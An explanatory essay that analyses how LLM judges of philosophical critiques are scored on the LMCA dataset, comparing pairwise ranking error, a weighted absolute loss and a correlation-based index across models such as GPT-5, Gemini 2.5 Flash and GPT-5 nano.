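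### Choosing the better of two critiques

The first of the two losses is the weighted pairwise ranking error rate described earlier. When a judge rates the worse of two critiques of the same position higher, its loss is the difference between the expert's two overall ratings.

This loss corresponds exactly to a simple decision. Suppose a user picks a position at random, then two critiques of it, and keeps the one that the judge rates higher. The loss is the average quality, on the expert's scale, that the user loses by relying on the judge instead of the expert. GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 results, scored 0.080, while random ratings scored 0.173. A user who follows random ratings keeps the worse critique half the time, so the average difference in quality within a pair must be about 0.35. A user who followed GPT-5 would therefore lose a little under a quarter of that difference on average.

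A tie should be penalized by half the difference between the expert's two ratings, because a user who tosses a coin to choose between the critiques will pick the worse one half the time. The paper's numerical example follows this rule, but its formula for ties appears to contain an error, since it halves the difference between the judge's own two ratings, which is always zero in a tie. With that formula, a judge that gave every critique the same rating would get a perfect score of zero. Under the rule in the example, it would score about 0.17, the same as random ratings.

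Weighting each pair by the difference between the expert's ratings suits a user who wants a good critique and doesn't mind getting the slightly worse of two nearly equal ones. Comparing critiques only within a position suits a user who has one position and several critiques of it, but it excludes the 163 of 442 positions that have only one critique. Averaging by position gives a position with two critiques as much influence as one with ten, which makes sense if users will bring a new position each time.

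The loss doesn't suit somebody who needs to know whether a critique is any good. Another critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument correctly objects that the second premise is really a claim about what people ought to do, and Cooper gave it a 1. If Opus 4 had given this critique 0.95, the pair would have added nothing to its loss, even though it rated the bad critique 0.9.

### Getting each rating right

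Researchers who want to find out whether a model can write a very strong critique need a judge whose 0.9 means roughly what an expert's 0.9 means. The second loss, which Cooper and colleagues call the custom weighted loss, is meant for such purposes. Writing |…| for the absolute difference between the judge's value and the expert's, it is

loss = 0.5 |overall| + 0.2 |strength × centrality| + 0.1 |clarity| + 0.1 |correctness| + 0.05 |dead weight| + 0.05 |single issue|

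If the expert's clarity rating is below 0.5, only two terms remain:

loss = 0.5 |overall| + 0.5 |clarity|

For the bad Aunt Dahlia critique, Cooper gave 0 for strength and correctness, and Opus 4 gave 0.9 and 1. Leaving aside the overall rating, they agreed on the other four scales. The loss is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73, where 1 is the worst possible.

Absolute error suits a user for whom being off by 0.4 is twice as bad as being off by 0.2. It also removes the reward for hedging in the example, where answering 0.17 or 0.83 raises the average error from 0.20 to 0.30. But, as Cooper and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't solve the problem of the average rating. In the table, a judge that always answers 0 does as well under absolute error as the hedging judge that is right 80% of the time. Real ratings are often between 0 and 1, so the effect on the dataset may be smaller.

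The product of strength and centrality is the best-justified part of the formula. Suppose a critique says that approval voting fails a vital criterion, but the criterion is in fact unimportant. One rater may call this a weak attack on a central claim (strength 0.3, centrality 0.9), while another calls it a strong attack on a minor claim (strength 0.9, centrality 0.3). Both products are 0.27. Scoring the scales separately would penalise a judge by 0.6 on each scale for describing the same flaw differently. The product estimates how far the critique refutes the position, which is what somebody deciding whether to revise an essay needs to know.

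The clarity rule serves a user who wants to throw out unintelligible critiques. If an expert can't tell what a critique means, the expert's rating of its strength is unreliable, and a judge should mainly recognise that the critique is unclear. The rule depends only on the expert's clarity rating, so a judge's own ratings can't affect which formula applies. The sharp cut-off is harder to defend. If a judge rates clarity at 0.9, the clarity term adds 0.205 to the loss when the expert's clarity rating is 0.49, but 0.039 when it is 0.51.

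The paper gives no reasons for the exact weights. The overall rating gets half of the total, and under the rubric, raters start from strength times centrality when choosing it. A mistake about how far a critique refutes the position therefore tends to count twice, with a combined weight of about 0.7. This weighting seems reasonable for a filter. Dead weight and single issue matter more for giving a writer feedback, so someone doing that might want to raise their weights from 0.05.

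### Two models that change places

The table compares three models from the 2025 results, with the half-widths of their 95% intervals.

| | Weighted pairwise error | Custom weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 ± 0.016 | 0.211 ± 0.009 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 ± 0.018 | 0.375 ± 0.016 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.152 ± 0.021 | 0.312 ± 0.010 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 ± 0.016 | – |
| Sample | 856 pairs from 255 positions | 933 critiques |

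Gemini 2.5 Flash does better than GPT-5 nano on the first loss but worse on the second. Among the 28 models with both scores, Flash ranks 12th on the first loss and 23rd on the second, while nano ranks 22nd and 11th.

The two intervals on the first loss overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference excludes zero. Treating the results as independent gives a difference of 0.034, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.062. Both models rated the same critiques, so a paired comparison would probably narrow this interval. On the second loss, the difference is 0.063, with an interval from 0.044 to 0.082. Flash's lead is the weaker of the two results, especially since luck may have helped this pair stand out from hundreds of possible pairs.

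The two losses mostly agree on the ranking, putting 319 of the 378 pairs of models in the same order and 54 in the opposite order, with ties in the rest. GPT-5 comes first on both, so somebody who can afford it doesn't need to choose between the losses, but the choice matters to somebody who wants a small, cheap model.

The paper doesn't explain the reversal. One possibility is that Flash orders critiques well but rates them at the wrong level. If two critiques should get 0.1 and 0.5, a judge that gives them 0.7 and 0.9 orders them correctly but is off by 0.5 on average, while a judge that gives both 0.3 doesn't distinguish them but is off by only 0.2. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a later study using the same dataset, found something similar in Qwen 3.6-27B. The model's pairwise error was about 0.11, far better than chance, but it gave an average rating of 0.72 to 58 model-written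 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Recalibrating Flash's ratings would show whether it has the same problem.

Differences in the samples and prompts may also have contributed. The second loss includes positions with only one critique. It also requires ratings on all the scales, whereas the researchers asked only for an overall rating in the prompt they published for the first loss.

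Flash is the better of these two models for choosing between two objections to an essay. The case for using nano as a filter is weaker than its score suggests, because its ordering of critiques isn't clearly better than random. Its score may only reflect ratings that were at about the right level overall. A constant judge would be a useful comparison, as it was for MSE, but the published results for the second loss don't include one.

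### How far the experts agree

Other experts don't match Cooper's ratings perfectly, so we can't expect a judge to. The researchers used the custom weighted loss to score three of these experts against Cooper's first ratings, as they would a model, and scored GPT-5 on the same critiques.

| Expert | Critiques | Expert's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 ± 0.016 | 0.208 ± 0.018 |
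| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 ± 0.023 | 0.204 ± 0.033 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 ± 0.024 | 0.211 ± 0.026 |

A second expert's loss is about two-thirds to four-fifths of GPT-5's. The difference, 0.045 to 0.069, is no larger than the gap between Flash and nano, give or take 0.01.

In a further test, four to six experts rated each of a small set of critiques and then spent seven to eight hours discussing 52 of them. Depending on the expert, their first ratings differed from the average of the experts' final ratings by 0.081 to 0.127, and their final ratings differed from it by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's ratings differed from that average by 0.169. The comparison favours the experts somewhat, because each expert's final ratings are part of the average.

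Some disagreements remained after the discussion. For example, one position was that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, and a critique of it was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Four experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70 because they disagreed about whether anyone defending the position would already have taken the point into account. A judge that answered 0.70 would match one expert's rating exactly but differ from another's by 0.57.

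A judge could also do well by recognising a critique's style, because the model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and the long ones by the researchers are almost always strong. Changing the loss wouldn't prevent this.

### Newer models and a third score

All of these scores are for models from 2025 or earlier. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Claude Opus 4.8 had a weighted pairwise error of 0.050, but that test was small and used a different selection of critiques, so the figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 0.080.

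The same study trained Qwen 3.6-27B on the expert ratings with a different loss from the one used for evaluation. The model gives a probability to each digit from 0 to 9, and training moves these probabilities towards a bell curve around the expert's rating. Training only on the average of the digits could have let the model predict 0.5 by splitting its probability between 0 and 1. In the longest run, the pairwise error on new critiques fell from 0.111 to 0.053, although the model never trained on pairs.

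The dataset, under the name LMCA, has also grown. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and tests of logical consistency and decision theory make up 20% each. Claude Opus 5 led the index in August 2026 with 73.6 ± 2.1 out of 100, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. On the decision theory test, Claude Fable 5 already answered 98% of the questions correctly. Once all the leading models score that close to the maximum, the test will hardly affect their order, despite its 20% weight.

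The index scores LMCA with a correlation rather than either of the two earlier losses. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, the score is now 100 times the Pearson correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average. This correlation measures how closely the two sets of ratings follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Adding 0.2 to every rating, or shrinking them all towards the middle by the same proportion, doesn't change it. The two judges that were right 80% of the time would therefore get the same score, and guessing the average rating every time would score nothing.

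Squared error hasn't disappeared entirely, though. If r is the correlation and Var(Y) is the variance of the experts' ratings, then the lowest MSE that a judge could reach after the best straight-line correction is

MSE after correction = (1 − r²) · Var(Y)

If all the correlations are positive, ranking judges by correlation gives the same order as ranking them by MSE after this correction. The new score addresses the objections about hedging and the average rating, and still uses squared error to measure the remaining differences. The researchers estimate that noise in the expert ratings limits even an excellent judge to a correlation of about 0.85, which would leave 28% of the variance unexplained.

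The correlation suits someone who can rescale the ratings or only wants to compare critiques. It can't show whether a rating of 0.9 means that a critique is excellent. This matters for another use that the paper describes, in which one model writes a new critique and a second model rates it after seeing three rated examples. If the second model rates every critique too high, it can still rank the writers correctly, but its ratings will overstate how good their arguments are.

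Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained models to avoid large gambles with money and other resources. Their checks for side effects included LMCA, which they used to test whether the training had damaged the models' reasoning. A model that became more cautious might also give less extreme ratings. This could change its MSE or absolute error even if it understood the arguments as well as before, but a uniform shift or shrinkage of the ratings would not change the correlation.
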